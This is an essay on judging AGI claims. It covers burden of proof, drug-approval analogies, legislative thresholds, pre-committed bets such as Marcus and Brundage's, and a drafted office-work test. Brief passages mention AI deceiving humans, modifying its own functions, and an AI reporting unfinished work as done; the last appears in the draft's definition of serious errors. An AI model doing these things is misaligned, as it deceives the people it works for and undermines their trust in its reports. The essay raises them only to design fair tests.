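Critics need evidence of their own once they say more than "you haven't shown it". "Language models can't plan" needs much more support than "nobody has shown that this model can plan a project", because it covers every language model, under every prompt and harness, while the second claim is only about the existing evidence. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, so anyone who had said that the model couldn't play them better would have been wrong.

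Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model fails a task 30 times in a row. If it could really do the task one time in ten, a run of 30 failures would still happen about 4% of the time:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

After 30 failures in a row, a tester can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures, and the conclusion still holds only for the prompt and settings the tester used. A critic like Searle, who argues that no program can understand anything, doesn't need trials but does have to defend the argument.

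Developers also make claims about what their models cannot do. A company may say that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and being wrong about that is far worse than exaggerating in an advertisement. Whoever makes the claim still has the burden of proof, but the amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm would result if the claim were false.

A judge has to decide a case even when the evidence is inconclusive, so courts use the burden of proof to determine who loses. Newspaper readers can leave open the question of whether Astra is AGI, but a regulator often has to decide it.

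### What drug approval does better

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the manufacturer, decides whether a drug is effective. Since 1962, the law has required manufacturers to show effectiveness through well-controlled studies before selling a drug. The company usually pays for and runs the trials, but it names the main outcome, or primary endpoint, in advance, such as the number of patients who die within five years. The FDA can object to the plan.

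Fixing the endpoint matters because chance will usually supply some good news. If researchers measure a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A developer with 20 benchmarks to choose from is in much the same position.

Some evidence suggests that the discipline works. In 2015 the health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had begun registering that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary care that a new treatment had to beat, but the drop is very large.

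Drug approval also shows that an evaluator can take money from the companies it evaluates and still judge them independently. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, but the law requires those fees, and a company that dislikes a decision can't seek approval from a different US agency. Epoch had neither protection when it negotiated with OpenAI.

Like an AI system on a benchmark, a medical treatment can do well on a proxy test without achieving the result the test is meant to predict. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. A large trial then found that patients who took either of two of the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats.

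But doctors, patients and drug manufacturers all agree that fewer deaths are better, whereas people disagree about what AGI is, so nobody can choose a primary endpoint for it without first taking a side. Drugs also stay the same after approval, while a company can change a model's settings overnight or replace the model within months. And the FDA can insist on evidence because it controls sales, but OpenAI doesn't need anybody's permission to talk about an AGI era.

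The comparison therefore works much better for a narrow claim, such as one that a model reads chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist. A hospital and a developer could agree on an endpoint for that claim within a week.

### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers would keep the narrow claims and give up the broad one. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps". One is that people assume they have the same goal because they use the same word. A developer can then build towards one meaning of AGI while the public assumes another, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "conceptual arbitrage".

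Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also concerned with who chooses the goals of AI research. Few organisations can afford the computing power for this research, so a handful of companies have a large say in its goals. A company that hopes to automate teaching doesn't have to ask a teacher what the job involves. The researchers think goals are often adopted because of incentives or luck, and they cite the emphasis on economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter. They also describe a "generality debt", in which developers who promise a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. This makes the system hard to test under normal conditions.

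They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one grand goal, and giving more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them. They take seriously the reply that researchers should just define AGI better, and they credit Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, with having done some of this. But they think the word now carries so many hopes and fears that even a careful definition won't control how people understand it. The news coverage of Astra supports them, since journalists gave three different definitions for Brockman's phrase.

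This is a good argument against organising a whole field around AGI. It is less helpful for judging a claim, because companies will keep saying "AGI" even if academics stop. Some of the traps also have little to do with the term. Developers chase high scores on benchmarks that never mention AGI, and questions from those benchmarks leak too.

Hanna and Bender are harsher. They think definitions of AGI mostly serve the people trying to build it, and they argue that promises of AGI have helped to win public support for data centres and to motivate limits on regulation. Their example of such a limit is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. They advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone who promises AGI might be "papering over".

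A definition can serve its author and still be a good one, though it is worth asking whose interests it serves. The definition in OpenAI's charter is so demanding that the company has yet to say plainly that a model meets it. Gubrud, who first used the term "artificial general intelligence", was worried about an arms race and had nothing to sell. Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, which was a poor guide to what the same kind of program could do in mathematics a year later.

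### What lawmakers have written

Lawmakers can avoid the word "AGI", but they still have to specify which systems a rule covers. Companies planning safety measures also need to know when a stricter precaution starts. The legal texts of 2025 and 2026 use very different thresholds.

| Text | What brings a system under it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules in force from August 2025) | More than 10²⁵ operations of computing in training | Extra safety duties, unless the developer shows they aren't warranted |
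| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports |
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill (2025) | Long autonomous operation, human-level cognition in most domains, possible self-modification | Close assessment by a federal programme |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Human-level ability across a broad range, the ability to disempower humanity, or one "precursor" trait | Prohibition |

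The great advantage of a threshold in computing power is that a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it, without judging whether the model will be intelligent. But the threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the model's capability, so an equally capable model could fall below it if somebody found a training method ten times as efficient.

Hawley's bill describes abilities instead, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. The phrase "most domains" is vague, but a vague threshold does limited harm if crossing it only means that the government examines the system more closely.

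The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law, but it would attach much heavier consequences to vague words. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Many people would call that AGI, and OpenAI uses "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is also a higher bar than matching it. The summary doesn't specify which humans to compare the machine with, though anyone who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

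The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

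The most promising part of the bill is its list of particular abilities, because evaluators can test for them without agreeing on what intelligence is. But the list needs thresholds, because if "deceive humans" has its usual meaning, GPT-4.5 qualified in 2025 when it persuaded interrogators in a Turing test that it was a person.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw systems that people already use. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about the leading ones. The sponsors also have an interest, since a ban seems more urgent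 if the danger is already here.

The bill would create a process similar to drug approval. Roll Call reports that companies would have to file plans with a new federal department before development and get its approval before public release. The department could demand the access that evaluators now have to request. After hearing from developers and critics, it could also replace phrases like "greatly accelerate" with numerical thresholds and publish them before any company trains a model. But politicians would appoint its head, and a new administration might change the thresholds for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

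*Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the letter-writing service Resistbot, answers the complaint about vagueness with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that laws routinely cover categories whose boundaries experts must interpret. He is right, and "effective" in drug law is one such category. But the FDA has had decades to work out what "effective" requires, and a company can ask the agency before starting a trial.

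The petition dates from a week after Astra's launch and had 271 signatures. It cites the recent declaration of the AGI era by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as one reason to act immediately. If the bill passed, OpenAI would have a strong reason to argue that its models fall short of human performance, and the company's opponents could quote Brockman in response.

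## How can both sides commit in advance to harder criteria?

Brockman and his critics would have had less to argue about if they had agreed on a test before Astra's launch. A pre-commitment is a public statement made before the result is known. It sets out the criterion, the judge, the deadline and what each side will concede. People who disagree about AI have made several pre-commitments, mostly as bets, and anyone writing a new one can learn from the clauses that caused trouble.

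### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most detailed example is Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Their bet, made on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus had already published versions of all ten.

| Task | Expected of | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|
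| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without inventions | Ordinary adults | 2022 and April 2024 |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it implies | Ordinary adults | 2022 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts | Ordinary adults | April 2024 |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adults | April 2024 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases | Experts | April 2024 |
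| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | Experts | 2022 |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The very best | April 2024 |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best | April 2024 |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The very best | April 2024 |
| Translate mathematical proofs into symbolic form | The very best | 2022 |

A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months. They only have to decide whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring is allowed, since nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without having seen a film. The two men left out robotics because hardware might advance unpredictably and Brundage had paid less attention to the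 field.

They later amended the mathematics task, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed it. The AI now has to translate 20 papers from different areas, and the papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or that take a little extra reading beyond them. The amount of extra reading is still listed as "TBA". They describe the amendment as a softening, but the AI must translate all 20 papers correctly. A system that translated 95% of such papers correctly would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

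If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even when his probability of winning, p, satisfies

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000, so p = 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%

Brundage could expect to gain only if he thought he was at least 91% likely to win, while Marcus only had to think his own chance was better than 9%. Marcus could reasonably take the bet whether he was certain that AI would fail or thought it would probably succeed, which is why the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Brundage's 91% is also a slightly unreliable guide to his beliefs, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner gains only the right to choose where the other's money goes.

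In early 2025, 54 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

### Did Marcus raise his own bar?

In 2022 Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet on five tasks: the four marked 2022 in the table, plus cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk would win if AI could do three of them in 2029. Within days, others had raised the stake to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk didn't take the bet.

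Two years later, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three tasks. He called this a clarification, and it fits the word "general", but it also made the offer safer for him.

In April 2024, Marcus was answering a bolder claim, Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. His list in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* therefore included the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, which only the most skilled people can do. That was fair, since someone who says a machine is smarter than any human has to compare it with the best humans. But Marcus also put persuasive legal briefs among the things "ordinary people do", though most people don't write them.

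The bet with Brundage combined the two lists, dropped the kitchen task, raised the pass mark from 60% to 80% and shortened the deadline. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks, and three of them mention a prize, so he needs at least one of those three. A system that could follow films, understand novels and write the long program would have won the 2022 bet for Musk but would be five tasks short in this one. Forecasters rate the two bets differently, and the same Metaculus page shows a 96% chance that AI will do at least three of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030.

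So the test became much harder, though Brundage agreed to it before the result. It was also no longer a test of AGI alone. Marcus and Brundage wrote that success would be "strong evidence" of generality, but they didn't say that anything less would rule it out. In early 2025, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus insisted that his own goalposts had not moved and repeated his old definition of AGI. He is right that the definition hadn't changed. He dates it to May 2023, but it was already in the 2022 letter to Musk.

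Others have since treated the ten tasks as a definition. In the Fortune article *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that the tasks illustrate what a well-educated adult can do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's complaint that Marcus moved the goalposts depends on the same reading. Marcus could settle this by saying which list applies to which claim. The 2022 list suits AGI better, and he was still citing it in 2025.

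### How the ten tasks stood in December 2026

On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. His "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" survives in quotations by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, and by others in the same forum thread. Requiring an AI to have succeeded at a task is stricter than the bet, which counts a task if it is feasible, even if nobody has built a system to do it.

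The evidence is strongest for video games. Astra matched human efficiency in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games when its reasoning was preserved. ARC Prize puts the cost of the 98.6% run at $17,332, far below the bet's limit. A judge might still object that small puzzles on a coloured grid aren't "almost any new video game".

Astra also formalised and verified a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This is harder than most of what the mathematics task requires, but it is one proof, and the amended task requires 20.

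The solution itself, which came from another OpenAI model, is the best candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. Whether this counts depends on how the judges interpret the task's requirement for "scientific" discoveries, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. They would also have to decide whether a famous theorem shifts a paradigm.

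Nobody seems to have published a test of films, novels, briefs or obituaries under the bet's conditions. Current models can probably produce a good example of each, but obituaries are easier to get wrong than they look. If each of 50 facts in an obituary had a 2% chance of being wrong, only about 36% of obituaries would be free of errors.

Models now write programs much longer than 10,000 lines. The "bug-free" requirement is the difficult part, since few programs of that length written by people would meet it. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post also pointed out that 10,000 lines in one programming language can express hundreds of times as much logic as in another.

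I know of no AI-written book or screenplay that independent judges have rated as prize-worthy. A reader sensibly suggested mixing new AI texts with prize-winning human ones to see whether judges can tell them apart.

Seven tasks therefore look feasible or nearly so, and Brundage needs eight. If the judges accept all seven, the outcome may depend on whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, a question that has little to do with why either man made the bet.

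Readers found other gaps. The bet sets no required success rate, so someone could pick the one brief in fifty with no invented cases. Films can be ambiguous. One reader described a long holiday argument about a film character, even though several of those arguing had seen the film more than five times. Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion and that "hard to say", followed by the considerations on each side, could be a great answer. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of judges very important, and the post doesn't name any.

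### Clauses that caused trouble elsewhere

The blogger Scott Alexander did name a judge, the writer Gwern, to settle any disagreement over a bet he made in June 2022. Alexander bet $100 that within three years AI would be able to draw scenes such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. An AI would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right "in every particular" for three of the five. Robots could replace the people in the prompts because some image models of the time refused to draw people.

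In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls announcing victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. An independent evaluation found them insufficient, and two more models failed in January 2024. ChatGPT 4o settled the bet in June 2025, according to a summary of his post. The disputed clause was "in every particular", because a hopeful viewer excuses errors of detail that someone else doesn't.

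Alexander's rule also required little reliability. A model that gets a scene right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one good picture in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of doing so for three or more of the five prompts. That was fine for a bet about whether AI could draw such scenes at all, but a company would expect an illustrator to get them right far more often.

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who was later at Epoch, bet against the idea that AGI was close, but they chose their milestones badly. They listed seven, including high scores on three benchmarks, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, and a robot that could wash and stack dishes at nearly human speed. They would lose if two or more happened by the end of 2025. One of them later admitted on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay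 win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very likely lose, because their timelines had been too long and they hadn't noticed that existing trends already suggested they would lose.

AI met the mathematics and benchmark milestones but not the robot or self-driving car targets. Two exam-like benchmarks could therefore decide a bet about the future of civilisation. The bet did include some good clauses, though. The medal counted only if the questions clearly hadn't been in the training data, and the robot could take at most 20% longer than an average person.

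With other commitments, it is hard to get anyone to run the test. In 2002, Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing Test by 2029, with Kurzweil betting that one would. Under its terms, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours of conversation. These rules protect the test from simple tricks, but they also mean that a machine can't settle the bet by passing five-minute tests, however many it passes.

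According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metaculus's main question on AGI requires a machine to pass a Turing test, show robotic ability, and score highly on both an exam benchmark and a programming benchmark. The robotic part involves assembling a model car, so a machine could do every desk job and still leave the question open. An easier Metaculus question refers to the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, but nobody has held that contest since 2019.

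Forrester deserves credit for writing down its own criteria for AGI in August 2025: learning new skills, building tools, and collaborating. But it also judged whether they had been met, and it declared that AGI had arrived while describing Astra as "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three. The 2025 text it quotes doesn't specify whether two would be enough. A Manifold user handled the same conflict more carefully in the market *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, listing the tasks in advance, promising to keep only a tiny stake, and offering to publish the conversations used to decide the outcome.

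Jensen Huang had a usable criterion too. Roytburg reports that Huang described AGI in March 2026 as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but didn't mention this when he announced in September that AGI had arrived. If Huang had named a judge and a deadline in March, someone could have checked whether AI had met his criterion.

### What forecasters got wrong

People who want a hard criterion tend to choose something that looks far away, but they have been bad at judging what is far away. In October 2026, Todd, who has written about AI timelines for years, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd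 thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen.

Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which was 28 years too late. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made an accurate forecast in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy" but had no bet on it.

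But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Someone who wants a criterion that will last should therefore prefer results in real workplaces to scores on a benchmark, even a very difficult one.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scored a different selection of forecasts and got a different result. Only one of its five settled predictions had come true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The four misses included Musk's claim about 2025 and a prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five cases is a very small sample, and the site collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, while Todd mostly scored numerical estimates from panels.

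The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, shows both good and bad practice. According to Lee, it grades its previous year's predictions, and counted two of the last ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It also has a good rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. But the last of its nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so Benaich will have to decide what it meant after seeing what happens.

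### Rediscovering general relativity

Hassabis's "Einstein Test" would be very hard to pass, and people could check the result. He would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Since the theory wouldn't be in the training data, the model couldn't simply recall it.

The test needs a more exact definition of success. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half of what his finished theory predicts. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. A fair version of the test could require the model to produce equations that correct Einstein's 1911 figure and account for the extra shift in Mercury's orbit.

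Leaks would be hard to prevent. A scanned physics book from 1905 may have a modern preface. The testers also know the answer, and they could give away much of the discovery by asking a question like "Could gravity be a matter of geometry?" They would have to write the prompts in advance and limit the number of attempts.

No existing model can take the test, because Einstein's work is in all of their training data. A developer would have to train a new model on much less text, and if it failed, the shortage of text might be to blame. Very few people could pass the test, so failure would tell us almost nothing about whether a machine had reached the level of an ordinary person, although passing would be very strong evidence of scientific ability.

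### How well scientists keep their promises

Scientists have more experience than AI companies with committing in advance. The heart-disease trials that named their main outcome beforehand were an example of preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, measurements and planned analysis before they see the data.

Researchers often depart from these plans. In 2021 the psychologist Aline Claesen and three colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Only two had followed the plan exactly. One other study disclosed every change, and nine disclosed none. In medicine, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found that researchers had added an average of more than five outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

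Some departures from a plan are sensible, for the same reasons that it can be honest to revise a criterion. For example, a researcher may find that a questionnaire was misprinted. But the record shows that publishing a plan isn't enough, and somebody has to compare the plan with the report. AI commitments need this comparison even more, since a company's launch announcement doesn't need a journal editor's approval.

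Forecasters have started to copy the better parts of this practice. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known essay on the future of AI and records what evidence would reverse each grade.

### Ten clauses

These cases, and the disputes over benchmarks, suggest ten things to agree on before a test.

| Clause | What to agree | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A sentence that could turn out to be false | Huang's "AGI has arrived" |
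| Ability | What the tasks stand for and what they leave out | Winograd schemas |
| Unseen tasks | Writing them after the developer has fixed the model | Leaked GSM8K questions |
| Human comparison | Who does the same tasks, with their failures counted | ARC-AGI-3's 100% for humans |
| Harness | One set of software and settings, or a score for each | Astra's 62.7% and 98.6% |
| Reliability and cost | Number of attempts, serious errors, supervision | Alexander's ten pictures |
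| Judge | Named people who can't tell whose work they're grading | Marcus and Brundage's panel |
| Deadline | A date, and what happens if nobody runs the test | Kurzweil and Kapor's wager |
| Amendments | Who can change the terms, and until when | SWE-bench Verified |
| Concessions | What each side will say after either result | ARC Prize's "receipt" |

It is easy to forget the amendment clause. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% chance that AI would score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark before then because of its faults. Ren and Khoja's other criteria are often more careful. For example, to test whether AI can write a number theory paper good enough for a top journal, they name Daniel Litt as judge, forbid detailed guidance and cap the computing cost at $100,000.

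The judge's independence matters as much as who the judge is. In *Open Thread 446*, Alexander says he kept the terms of a large bet about the origin of COVID private to avoid biasing the superforecaster polls that would settle it. A public claim about AI can't have secret terms, but graders can judge work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it.

### A draft for remote office work

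Remote office work is a good subject for an agreement because companies want to sell AI for it and it needs no robot. Existing scores don't settle the matter. Astra's result on operating a computer came from tasks that took it about 40 minutes each, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but an office worker also has to handle jobs that last for days. A developer and a critic might sign something like this:

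1. The developer claims that its system can do remote office work as well as an experienced office worker.
2. The work includes correspondence, scheduling, bookkeeping, spreadsheets and calls, and also noticing when information is missing and asking for it. It excludes physical tasks. Passing does not establish AGI.
3. After the developer has fixed the model, an independent evaluator draws 400 assignments at random from the recent work of 40 organisations. They take a person from one hour to two weeks, and eight hours on average. The evaluator uses each assignment only once.
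4. Two people with at least three years' experience do each assignment for their normal pay, with ordinary office software.
5. The system uses settings that any customer can buy, and the same ones throughout. Testers answer its questions as a colleague would but give no other help.
6. The system gets one attempt at each assignment. It passes if its acceptance rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than five points below the people's, if it makes no more serious errors per assignment, and if it costs no more, including any time people spend supervising it. A serious error is one that loses over $1,000, exposes private information, or reports unfinished work as done.
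7. Experienced managers accept or reject the work without knowing who did it. A panel of three named people, one chosen by each side and one by both, settles disputes.
8. The evaluator publishes the result by 30 June 2028. If the developer hasn't submitted a system in time, it withdraws the claim.
9. Both sides must sign any change made before the first assignment. After that, the panel may remove a faulty assignment, but only before it sees the results, and the evaluator publishes the score with and without it.
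10. If the system passes, the critic says publicly that it does remote office work at human level, and stops citing such work as something AI can't do. If it fails, the developer says so as prominently as it made the claim.

The supervision rule addresses complaints like one from the economist Basil Halperin, who told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his old playlists to another music service, but that he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours".

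### Attacking the draft

A developer's statistician would object to the sixth clause. Suppose the system and the people are equally good, and managers accept 85% of the work from each. With 400 assignments, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points, so the system would pass only about 63% of the time. Using 1,000 assignments would raise that to about 95%. It would also raise the cost of paying two people $40 an hour for each assignment from $256,000 to about $640,000, which a company that trains such models could still afford.

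A critic should worry more about rare disasters. Even if the system made no serious errors in 400 assignments, its true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, a firm that gave it 10,000 assignments a year might face 75 serious errors. The agreement could require a larger separate test of dangerous situations, such as a supplier's email with new bank details, but a long period of real use would be better evidence.

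The human comparison has a loophole because "ordinary office software" may soon include an AI assistant, and people working at home may use one even if the rules forbid it. The test would then compare one AI system with a person using another. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to supervise the people and specify which tools they may use.

Developers could also keep submitting systems until one passes. If a system that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that submits five such versions has about a 23% chance of at least one passing. The evaluator should register every attempt before it starts and publish all the results. A company could also practise in private, but that is a smaller problem if the final assignments are new.

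Blind grading may fail if managers recognise a machine's style. The evaluator can ask them to guess whether a human or a machine did each piece of work, as in a Turing test, and publish how often they were right. If they guess well, their prejudices for or against AI could affect the result, so the panel should recheck a sample using fixed marking rules.

The choice of the 40 organisations could bias the test in either direction. A developer would prefer well-organised firms with written procedures, and a critic would want disorganised ones where only one person knows where the contracts are. Drawing firms at random from a business register would help, although those that agree to share their records will probably be better organised than average.

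A developer might also pass with an expensive model and then sell a cheaper one under the same name, much as OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had announced. The claim should cover only the version tested, and the critic should be able to request a retest when the developer changes the model.

The critic could also find a way out after a pass, by saying that office work was never a sign of intelligence. The draft allows this unless they had said otherwise earlier, because it covers only a claim about office work. If the developer wants a larger concession, it should ask for one in the tenth clause, and the critic can ask for a harder test in return.
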